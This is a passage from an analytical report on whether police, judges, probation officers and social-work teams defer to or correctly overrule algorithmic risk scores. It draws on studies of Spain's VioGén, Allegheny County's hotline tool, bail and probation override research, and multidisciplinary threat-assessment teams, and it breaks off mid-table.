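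VioGén's questions cover the violence so far, the aggressor, the victim's circumstances and aggravating factors. The officer can draw on witnesses and police databases as well as the victim's answers. A formula gives more weight to the factors that research has linked most closely to repeated violence and produces one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The level largely determines what the police do. A woman at the lowest levels mostly gets follow-up calls, while a woman at the extreme level may get a guard around the clock. Officers repeat the assessment periodically.

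Spain's Interior Ministry has not published VioGén's formula. A 2017 study by a ministry psychologist and his team found AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Those values are respectable for a risk tool. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, for the risk of homicide, which can automatically raise a woman's risk level. The number of women rated high risk then almost doubled.

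Officials told the Times that officers keep VioGén's risk level about 95% of the time. The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study, five years before the homicide calculation existed. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), a legal analysis of the system, takes the same figure from an Eticas Foundation audit.

It is also unclear which changes the officers could make. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that they can raise the level. The Times reports that officers learn to overrule VioGén when the evidence calls for it, but does not say whether they can lower the level. If they can only raise it, an officer who thinks VioGén's level is too high has to accept it anyway, so her acceptance would not show that she agrees with it.

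#### What the homicide figures show

The Times also looked at judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These figures alone don't give an error rate, which would also require knowing how many women got each rating and were not killed. They are nevertheless often taken as evidence that the software fails more than half the time.

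At the time of the investigation, VioGén rated about 83% of active cases at the lowest levels. Suppose that the same was true in the years when the 98 women died:

| | Negligible or low | Medium or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 83% | 17% |
| Deaths expected if ratings were unrelated to danger | 81 | 17 |
| Actual deaths | 55 | 43 |

On this assumption, a woman rated medium or higher was nearly four times as likely to die as a woman rated lower. More than half of the victims had low ratings because most women did. The true difference in danger may have been greater, because women with higher ratings got more protection.

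This calculation is rough because the share of women with low ratings may have changed over the years and active cases differ from new ones. The ministry objected to the Times's analysis on the separate grounds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in some a different partner was the killer. The ministry has not released the ratings of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. Sanz Gallardo writes that 55 of the 247 had low or negligible ratings, but the 55 come from the group of 98.

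Figures on repeated violence are a fairer test, because until 2019 VioGén was designed to predict repeated violence, not homicide. The ministry says that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm, and that about 15% of all cases involve repeat attacks. If these figures measure the same thing, women rated at low risk were harmed again almost as often as women in all cases, although protection may again have kept the overall figure down.

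These numbers don't show whether the officers deferred to the score. To determine that, we would need to know what evidence they had when they accepted the ratings. In Hemid's case, neighbours told the Times that the police had not interviewed them, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble. Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. An officer who knew little about the case could have made the same mistake without any software.

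#### The 2025 overhaul

Spain's government announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Officers have to enter more information, agencies can share information more easily, and some victims will get personalised protection plans.

More information could improve the software's ratings and also give officers better grounds for disagreeing with them. Sanz Gallardo thinks the new version gives officers more room to use their judgement, but she also describes pressures that it may not remove. The first rating officers see can shape how they interpret everything else, they have many other cases, and each rating level comes with a ready-made set of police measures.

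### Why 95% agreement does not measure deference

We can't tell from the 95% figure whether Spanish officers defer to VioGén or catch its errors well. Suppose software produces 1,000 yes-or-no scores, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers accept 950 and change 50. Depending on which 50 they change, the number of wrong scores could fall to 50 or rise to 150.

| Scores that reviewers change | Errors they correct | Errors they add | Errors at the end | Share of wrong scores they accept |
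|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 chosen at random | 5 | 45 | 140 | 95% |
| 50 right ones | 0 | 50 | 150 | 100% |

The reviewers' acceptance rate is 95% in every case, but their effect on the number of errors ranges from cutting it in half to increasing it by half.

If 100 of 1,000 scores were wrong, a perfect reviewer would change those 100 and accept the other 90%. If she could only raise scores, as in Spain, and half of the errors were too high, she could correct only the 50 that were too low and would accept 95%. So a Spanish officer with perfect judgement could, in principle, have the same acceptance rate as one who hardly reads the file.

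The last column of the table is more informative, but it doesn't quite measure deference either, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong score might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can distinguish deference from the reviewer's own error by asking her to decide before she sees the score and then letting her change her mind.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a right answer in 38.

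The experts rarely switched, and slightly more than half of their switches were wrong. The 38 wrong switches are about 7% of all 560 assessments, but experts could only give in to wrong advice when the advice was wrong and contradicted them. Unless that happened in every assessment, they gave in at a rate higher than 7%. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

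In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The cadets' rate of automation bias was less than half the public's, but they did not seem more willing to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

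### Child welfare workers who saw wrong scores

A more realistic test would show professionals wrong scores in real cases. Doing this on purpose with reports of child abuse would be unethical, but it happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out how the staff of the county's child abuse hotline responded.

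These call workers decide which reports to send to an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with child welfare, the courts and other services. It predicts whether the child will be reported again or placed in care outside the home. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, though a worker can still close it if a supervisor agrees.

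For some time, a technical fault made the tool read some records as zeros, as if the events in them had never happened. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers did use the tool. They sent about 45% of reports to investigators both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different reports. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory mark when scored correctly, the share they sent to investigators rose from 58% to 71%.

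The workers did not follow the tool blindly either. They sent 66% of all the reports it had marked as mandatory to an investigator, but only 57% of those it had marked wrongly. The difference is modest, and they still sent on wrongly marked reports more often than the average report.

Workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range. In the most serious cases, workers were about as likely to send a report to investigators when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct.

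This is good evidence that trained staff can avoid some errors of omission, but these errors were unusually easy to catch. The workers could look up the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. A score counts as "wrong" in this study only if it differs from what the model should have produced, so the study cannot show how workers respond when the software works as designed but the model is wrong about the family.

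It is also hard to know whether the workers noticed when a score looked odd. A worker who read the records and never looked at the score would also seem to correct it, because the right score came from the same records. Decisions changed after August 2016, so not everyone ignored the tool, but some workers may have paid it little attention. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind its scores. But they might then have trusted that information and stopped checking the records.

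A threat assessor is in a similar position when software has missed a police report that she can find herself, but she is in a worse one when all the facts are correct and the only question is how much they matter.

### Deferring in some cases and not in others

A reviewer may also defer more readily when assessing some people than others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested deference by giving participants predictions of how well teachers would perform that conflicted with other evidence. They told participants that the predictions came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, which the researchers took as evidence against automation bias. However, participants may have deferred too much to both.

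In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference. The researchers did not find selective adherence in a later experiment with civil servants, so officials may not behave this way.

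An average could hide reviewers' deference to the score. Suppose a school counsellor dismisses half of the false flags on white pupils and none of those on Black pupils. If she sees equal numbers of each, she dismisses a quarter of the false flags overall. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that she checks the software's work only when it flags white pupils.

### A judge who rejected a low rating

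The Basque Country, in northern Spain, has its own domestic violence tool, the EPV. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes the case of María, a pseudonym for a woman who received a low rating from the EPV in 2018. Her former husband had not threatened to kill her, and she had told the police she did not fear for her life. But he was stalking her and her daughter, and their mental health had suffered.

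Julián García, one of the paper's authors, was the judge in a case that closely matches María's. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports his account of it. The man watched the house from a bench and rang the doorbell at night, which woke the woman and her daughter. García considered the risk high and granted a protection order. The tool gives a lot of weight to weapons and physical violence, and it did not count the stalking.

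García knew a fact that the tool left out, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. He told his co-authors that he had thought "there is some type of mistake here". The police report gave the rating without explaining it, and his repeated attempts to learn more failed. He also knew that a lawyer could use the low rating to argue against him.

He had good reason not to trust it. The psychologists who developed the tool tested it on 1,081 cases, of which the police had classed 269 as severe. At the cutoff they recommended, it missed 140 of the severe cases, or 52%. Of the 801 cases it classed as not severe, about 17% were severe, compared with 25% of all the cases, so a low rating did not lower the chance that a case was severe by much. These figures come from the original version, and the Basque police now use a revised one with different scoring.

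García's case shows that a judge can go against a low rating, but not how often judges do. It also does not show whether the tool was wrong about the man, because the accounts do not report what he did after the protection order.

The Basque police also review the tool's ratings before sending them to court. A chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch that officers can raise a rating but never lower it, and that they normally do raise it. The force does not count these changes, so it cannot say how often officers make them.

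### Why police and judges might differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance among judges. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of a sentencing tool in Virginia, which found that the tool's influence on judges weakened over time, whereas it should have grown if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves. They also note that several studies found judges often overruled tools. In a laboratory experiment on bail decisions by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

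In the randomised trial of the PSA, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Like VioGén's 95%, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges who had not seen the recommendation made the same decision. If that was also about 70%, the tool hardly influenced judges' decisions. Error rates were similar with and without the tool, which fits that explanation but would also fit judges who accepted good and bad advice about equally often, as the medical experts did.

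Some evidence points to more deference than the review suggests. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' account of the results, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but, for violent offences, were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly low.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 1975 study in which judges seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation when they set bail, although they said they considered many factors. Judges who resist a score may therefore still defer to another person.

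The review covers mostly American research on a few tools. Judges in Spain have sometimes relied on VioGén's ratings. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order against her husband, who had punched and choked her. VioGén had rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record, and her husband killed her about a month later. In 2018, a judge in Castellón relied partly on a low rating in refusing to stop a father from seeing his two daughters. The father killed them seven months later. These cases came to light because they ended in killings, so they are weak evidence of how often judges rely on the ratings.

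The officers were accepting or changing a level of risk, while the judges were making a decision about a defendant and may have had aims besides preventing crime. We therefore can't conclude from the 95% and the 70% that police defer and judges do not. A judge can agree with a risk score and still depart from the recommendation that comes with it.

There are still reasons to expect some difference. Probably the most important is that the officer who reviews a VioGén level has usually just entered the answers that produced it, so she has no separate evidence to check it against unless she knows something the form does not ask about. A judge may hear from the victim, the accused and their lawyers, and so learn things that never went into the score. The Allegheny call workers likewise had the telephone call and the county's records.

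Workload may matter too. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a woman's risk level means more work for a force that is already short-staffed. But judges are often rushed as well. García says examining judges in the Basque Country sometimes have to decide within an hour.

Judges also have to explain their decisions in public, and some American judges have to win elections. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which this kind of accountability reduced automation bias. But in the experiment with pilots, imposed accountability did not help, and only the pilots who felt accountable did better. An officer may feel less responsible for a rating that came from the ministry's software. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such tools, told the Times that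 VioGén "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility".

A fair comparison would first record how police officers and judges decide the same files without scores, then show both groups the same wrong scores. Until someone does this, the most likely explanation for the difference between them is that a reviewer's profession matters less than what the reviewer knows apart from the score. If so, a threat assessor who interviews the person and his family would be better placed to disagree with the software than one who only reads the messages it flagged.

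## When reviewers overrule the score, are they right?

Where researchers have checked, reviewers who overrule the score are mostly wrong. The best-studied reviewers are prison and probation officers, who score people with a tool and may then replace its risk level with a higher or lower one. The agency keeps both levels on file, so researchers can later see who reoffended and which level predicted it better.

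### Overrides in prisons and probation

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025, *Psychology, Public Policy, and Law*) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adult and young offenders. Some of the studies separately analyzed people whose risk levels officers had changed. For these people, the tools' original levels had an AUC of 0.674, and the officers' levels had an AUC of 0.593.

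Someone guessing which of two such people had reoffended would be right about 67% of the time using the tool's levels, but only about 59% of the time using the officers' levels. The officers' changes lost nearly half of the tool's advantage over a coin toss. This loss affects only the people whose levels they changed, so the ratings of the whole caseload get worse by much less.

Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the tool's risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the overrides were upward. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. A tool that is right on average will rate some people too high and others too low, so staff who raise 16 levels for every one they lower are probably responding to more than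 the tool's mistakes, and one likely reason is fear of being blamed for a later crime.

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers. The officers score each person on 15 factors, and the total places them at one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of these people, nearly always upward, although a supervisor had to approve every change. The study measured whether each person had any new arrest within two years.

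| Kind of override | People | AUC of the tool's levels | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Much of the loss of accuracy came from a blanket policy. Federal rules let officers raise the risk level of anyone convicted of a sex offence, and officers put 93% of the people they raised for this reason at the highest level. With nearly everyone at the same level, the AUC was bound to be near 0.5. The courts have since changed the rule. Cases where officers used their own discretion are a better measure of individual judgement, and there the AUC still fell, though only from 0.67 to 0.63.

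The officers had to explain their discretionary overrides in writing. The most common reason, given in a quarter of cases, was a drug or alcohol problem. More than half of the reasons concerned things the tool already measures, including substance abuse, criminal history and employment. An officer who raises a man's level because of his drug problem is therefore often counting the problem twice. Grove and Meehl predicted this kind of override, in which a professional gives the ordinary facts a different weight without knowing a special fact like the broken leg. The study does not give separate results for each reason, so it can't show whether officers did better when they knew something the tool did not.

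Lowering levels did not clearly work better than raising them. Cohen and colleagues describe a study of 3,646 people in Canada in which officers lowered 144 levels and raised 93. The AUC among those cases also fell.

### Is this a fair test?

An AUC calculated only on the overridden cases can make a good override look bad. Suppose officers learn that 100 people with low and moderate ratings have all joined a violent gang, and they raise everyone's rating to high. If half of them go on to offend, the officers were right to worry. But everyone in the group now has the same rating, so the AUC within the group is 0.5.

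A fairer test is whether people whose ratings officers raise offend more often than people with the same original rating whose ratings officers leave unchanged. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, allows this comparison for 58,524 people. The table shows the share arrested within a year.

| Tool's rating | Officer kept the rating | Officer raised it to high |
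|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

People whose rating officers raised to high offended about as often as the tool's original rating implied, and much less often than people the tool itself rated high.

Defenders of overrides can reply that the higher level brought closer supervision, which may have prevented crimes. Officers had 3.1 contacts a month with or about the low-rated people they raised to high, compared with 1.1 for those they left at low. Low-rated people with any kind of override were also five times as likely to get treatment through the probation office. As in John's case, a prevented crime would then appear in the records as a false alarm. Closer supervision may also uncover offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would raise the arrest figures.

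The 2020 study answers this argument badly. It points out that 15% of the overridden people were arrested again, whether they are grouped by their old levels or their new ones. But both groupings contain the same people, so the overall rate would be the same however well supervision worked.

The earlier figures are better evidence. Officers had about as many contacts (3.3 a month) with the people whom the tool rated high, and police still arrested 32% of them. Similar supervision could hardly have cut the rate among equally dangerous people to 4%. It might have cancelled out a smaller difference, but it would have had to do so almost exactly at all three levels. The groups may differ in other ways, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

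About nine in ten of the low-rated people whom officers raised to high were raised because of the policy on sex offences. The 928 low-rated people whom officers raised by only one level are better evidence of individual judgement, since about 70% of those overrides were discretionary. They had 1.6 supervision contacts a month, only slightly more than other low-rated people, and police arrested 3.6% of them, compared with 4.0% of those whose ratings officers left unchanged. The officers do not seem to have picked out people who were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

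A reviewer may consider both how serious an offence would be and how likely it is. A 1% chance of a murder may deserve more attention than a 30% chance of shoplifting, but a study that counts all arrests equally will count a reviewer who acts on that view as mistaken. The federal figures offer little evidence that officers who raised ratings were identifying more serious risks. Police arrested 0.6% of people with low scores for violence, whether officers had raised their rating to high or left it at low. However, 0.6% of the raised group is only about eight people, so the study could have missed a real difference.

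Reviewers may also override a score because they are considering who can be helped. A probation officer might raise the risk rating of a man with an addiction so that he gets treatment, which she thinks he would respond to. A risk score estimates how likely he is to offend, not how much treatment would change that. If she is right, her override could prevent more crime than following the score would, even if it makes the ratings less accurate. Testing this would require assigning the extra supervision at random. Some officers also raised people's ratings only because they required more work, for instance because a court had ordered electronic monitoring. Such an override is a decision about staff time, not a judgment about danger.

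Threat assessors could use these defences more readily than probation officers, because the violence they are trying to prevent is rarer and far worse. They may also learn of a specific threat or weapon that was not included in any tool's score. The probation studies therefore can't show how often a threat assessor's overrides are right, but they give some reason to be suspicious if nearly all of those overrides raise the assessed risk.

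### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Judges depart from risk tools in the other direction, at least in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release someone on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the PSA in which clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or criminal record.

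*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 69.9% when the judge had not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

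Finding out whether the PSA reduced errors is harder, because of selective labels: nobody knows what the people who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of the problem. Let *p* be the share of all people who would be arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond, *m* the share whom the judge released and police then arrested, and *c* the share who got cash bail. The judge's misses are *m*. The people who rightly got cash bail make up *p* − *m*, so the false alarms are the rest of the cash bail group:

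false alarms = *c* − (*p* − *m*) = *c* + *m* − *p*

Nobody can observe *p*, but it should be about the same in both groups because the case number decided who was in which. It therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's false alarms from the other's. The data published by Imai and colleagues give these figures for new crimes:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
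| Cash bail (*c*) | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |
| Misses (*m*) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| False alarms (*c* + *m* − *p*) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 points |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. With slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in misses, false alarms or total errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Seeing the recommendations also did not noticeably help the judge choose which ones to overrule.

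They also compared the judge with the PSA on its own. The PSA never decided a case alone, so they could calculate only a range for its errors. Even at the most favourable end of that range, the PSA would usually have produced more false alarms than the judge. The judge was clearly preferable if missing a violent offence is considered no more than about 2.9 times as bad as imposing an unnecessary cash bail. Above that ratio, the results do not settle which is better.

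This favours human review, but it may reflect the judge's leniency more than skill. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool that recommends bail more often than the judge imposes it will usually produce more false alarms, even if it is just as good at identifying dangerous people. The county could have removed some of those false alarms without a judge by raising the threshold for recommending bail.

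The trial may also have involved only one judge. Both papers mostly refer to "the judge", and Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. If so, the 1,891 cases can show fairly precisely how the tool affected that judge, but they provide little evidence about how it would affect anyone else.

### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided both problems by comparing each of 62 judges with an equally lenient algorithm. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States. The city's algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

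If a judge released 80% of her defendants, the researchers compared them with the 80% who had the lowest scores, to see which group would include more people who missed court or were arrested again. The judge had jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers used the results of more lenient judges to estimate what those defendants would have done if released, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had. They could do this because the judges' shifts largely determined who heard each case.

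About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random, though this figure is very uncertain. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct. The actual rate among the 83% who were released was 15.9%, so the detained defendants would, if anything, have been less likely to commit misconduct than those released.

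The judges might have had another goal, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups more equally. The researchers found much the same result when they counted only violent crimes, weighted offences by their cost to society, or looked at different groups of defendants separately. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants.

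The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck alone doesn't explain this, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half well. These judges did not overrule the algorithm less often than the others. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. An organisation that chooses reviewers for their experience may therefore not get people who are good at overruling the algorithm.

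#### What the better judges knew

To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm uses. The model shows what the judges would have decided if they had applied their usual habits to those facts consistently. The better judges did better than their model, so they were probably responding to useful information when they departed from their habits. The worse judges did worse than their model, so they would have improved by applying the same habits more consistently.

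The extra information came mostly from a written report, which describes the charges in detail and may mention that the person is homeless or that a court officer thinks he is a danger to someone. These judges usually decide before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. Compared with the better judges, the worse ones were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is strongly related to risk. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge is related to risk.

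In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted strongly to unrelated cases. After a hearing about a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. A threat assessor might do the same in the weeks after a widely reported attack.

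These findings are only suggestive, because the researchers couldn't reliably tell which judges were in the best 10%. For these comparisons, their "high-skill" group included every judge with at least a 10% chance of being better than the algorithm, so some of its members were probably worse. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, and few threat assessment teams will ever have enough cases with known outcomes to identify their best reviewers this way.

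Being more answerable to the public seems to have made judges more cautious without making them better at deciding whom to jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a follow-up by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They went back to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates changed little.

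### When judges want something other than an accurate prediction

Bail is a relatively simple test, because the judges in that city are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge at sentencing also has to consider what punishment the defendant deserves. The Virginia tool that Stevenson and Doleac studied was meant to help judges find low-risk people who could be kept out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often went against its recommendations, and a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when they did.

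Some of these departures may have been deliberate. Youth predicts reoffending well, but many people also think it is a reason for mercy, so a judge may give a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the tool recommends without doubting its prediction. Judges who departed from the tool gave Black defendants longer sentences, which is harder to defend and may reflect bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The overrides may therefore have prevented some crime while increasing imprisonment. The researchers assumed that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning the people they did, following the tool would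 have led to more crime than the researchers estimated.

### When people and software do better together

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. An organisation with similar results would conclude that the combination works if it only compared its reviewers' accuracy before and after they got the software. It would not learn that the reviewers were making the software's results worse.

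*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people alone were better than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was better. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong. Combinations did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images, which is discouraging for threat assessment. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they tested much weaker AI than organisations can use now.

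The results from the eastern city fit this pattern, since the algorithm was better than most of the judges and their overrides made things worse. Dane County fits less well. The judge made fewer false alarms than the PSA would have made alone, but seeing the PSA's recommendations did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. A reviewer who is better than the software may still gain nothing from it if she already knows most of the information it provides.

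## Does a team of different professions catch more than one reviewer?

A team probably catches more errors than one reviewer, as long as its members know different things about the case and share them. The evidence is indirect, because the best experiment on teams involved only social workers, the best study of mixed professions involved no software, and neither was about threats.

### What each profession knows

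A psychologist can judge what someone's words and behaviour show about his mental state. She looks for signs such as fixation, a preoccupation with a person or a cause that grows while his work and relationships deteriorate. She also looks for other explanations, including innocent ones. A pupil who writes about killing his classmates may be planning an attack, but he may also be suicidal or writing a horror story.

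A criminologist knows roughly how often people in similar situations become violent, which helps when a meeting focuses on alarming details. She also knows where police data are weak. For example, a man may have no record of domestic violence because his partner never called the police. The tool can have weaknesses too. The Spanish firm Dribia audited RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalonia's prisons, and found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but the tool failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). A reviewer who knows this can check a young prisoner's low score more carefully.

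Social workers and police officers know more about what is happening in the person's life now. A social worker may know that he is about to lose his home or his children. A police officer can find out whether he owns a gun and whether neighbours have complained about him.

People from different professions also weigh the same facts differently. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues asked several groups to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison. Specialists in crime and prisons gave more weight to things that can change, such as a poor response to psychological treatment, while data scientists more often picked fixed facts, such as a history of violence. In later discussions, the specialists called any risk above 30% high, but some of the data scientists didn't consider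 even 50% high. Members of a mixed team could therefore agree on a prisoner's percentage risk and still disagree about what to do.

### From referral to plan

Suppose a company's software flags an email from Martin, a warehouse worker dismissed three weeks ago. In it, he tells his former manager that she will soon know how it feels to lose everything. The coordinator of the threat assessment team first checks whether anyone is in immediate danger, in which case she would call the police at once. She finds no sign of this, so she asks each team member to look into the case and calls a meeting for the next morning.

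She opens the meeting with the email, the medium risk score, and a personnel file that shows nine quiet years in the job. Everybody has already read these, and the others report next.

- The criminologist says that angry messages after a dismissal are common and that few of them lead to violence.
- The police officer has found no convictions, but Martin legally owns a shotgun.
- The psychologist has read all 40 of his emails. The early ones ask for his job back, and the recent ones are only about the manager.
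- The social worker has learned that Martin's landlord will evict him on Friday.

Few people would be alarmed by any one of these facts, but together they describe a man who is fixated on one person, has a weapon, and whose situation will get worse on a known date. The team goes through a structured list of risk factors and discusses what Martin might do, to whom, and what might set him off. It decides the risk is high.

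The team then makes a plan. The police officer will visit Martin and ask him to hand over the shotgun for now. The social worker will try to delay the eviction. The company will warn the manager and give Martin one person to contact about his final pay. Somebody writes down who will do what and by when, and they all agree to meet again on Monday.

In principle, a single reviewer could have found all this out, though she could not have carried out the plan alone. To find it out, she would have needed access to police, housing and personnel records, and she would have had to think of checking each of them.

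### What extra reviewers could add

Reviewers can also correct one another's mistakes, even if they have the same training. In the example from the start of this reference, the reviewers passed on 80% of 90 dangerous people and 5% of about 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose three people, each as accurate as those reviewers, judge every case separately, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Who passes a case on | Dangerous people passed on (of 90) | Harmless people passed on (of 1,000) |
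|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 50 |
| Any one of the three | 89 | 143 |
| At least two of the three | 81 | 7 |
| All three together | 46 | 0 |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. The other two rules mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If all three reviewers must agree before the team acts, the team misses 44 dangerous people, more than twice as many as one reviewer would. An organisation that says "a team reviews every case" without explaining what happens when the team disagrees has therefore left out something important.

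The table overstates how many dangerous people a team would catch, because reviewers who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 12 of the 18 dangerous people whom a single reviewer misses have files that would reassure anybody. A majority of three would then catch about 77 instead of 81. This tendency to make the same mistakes is probably the best argument for mixing professions. A psychologist who has read the emails and a police officer who has checked the gun register are less likely to make the same mistake than two psychologists who have read the same file.

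### A trial with teams of social workers

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Three or four teams meet every weekday morning. They go through each new report, look up the family's history and talk until they all agree. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

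The tool resembles the one in Allegheny County and uses the same scale from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, with an AUC of 0.76. It relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new report, so the teams always had important information that the tool lacked.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. The tool's developers randomly assigned whether the team could see the score for each household. When the score was available, the teams wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time. Grimon and Mills then looked up the children in statewide hospital records. Hospital admissions for injuries were a good choice of outcome because they don't depend on what the child protection agency decided to record.

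| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
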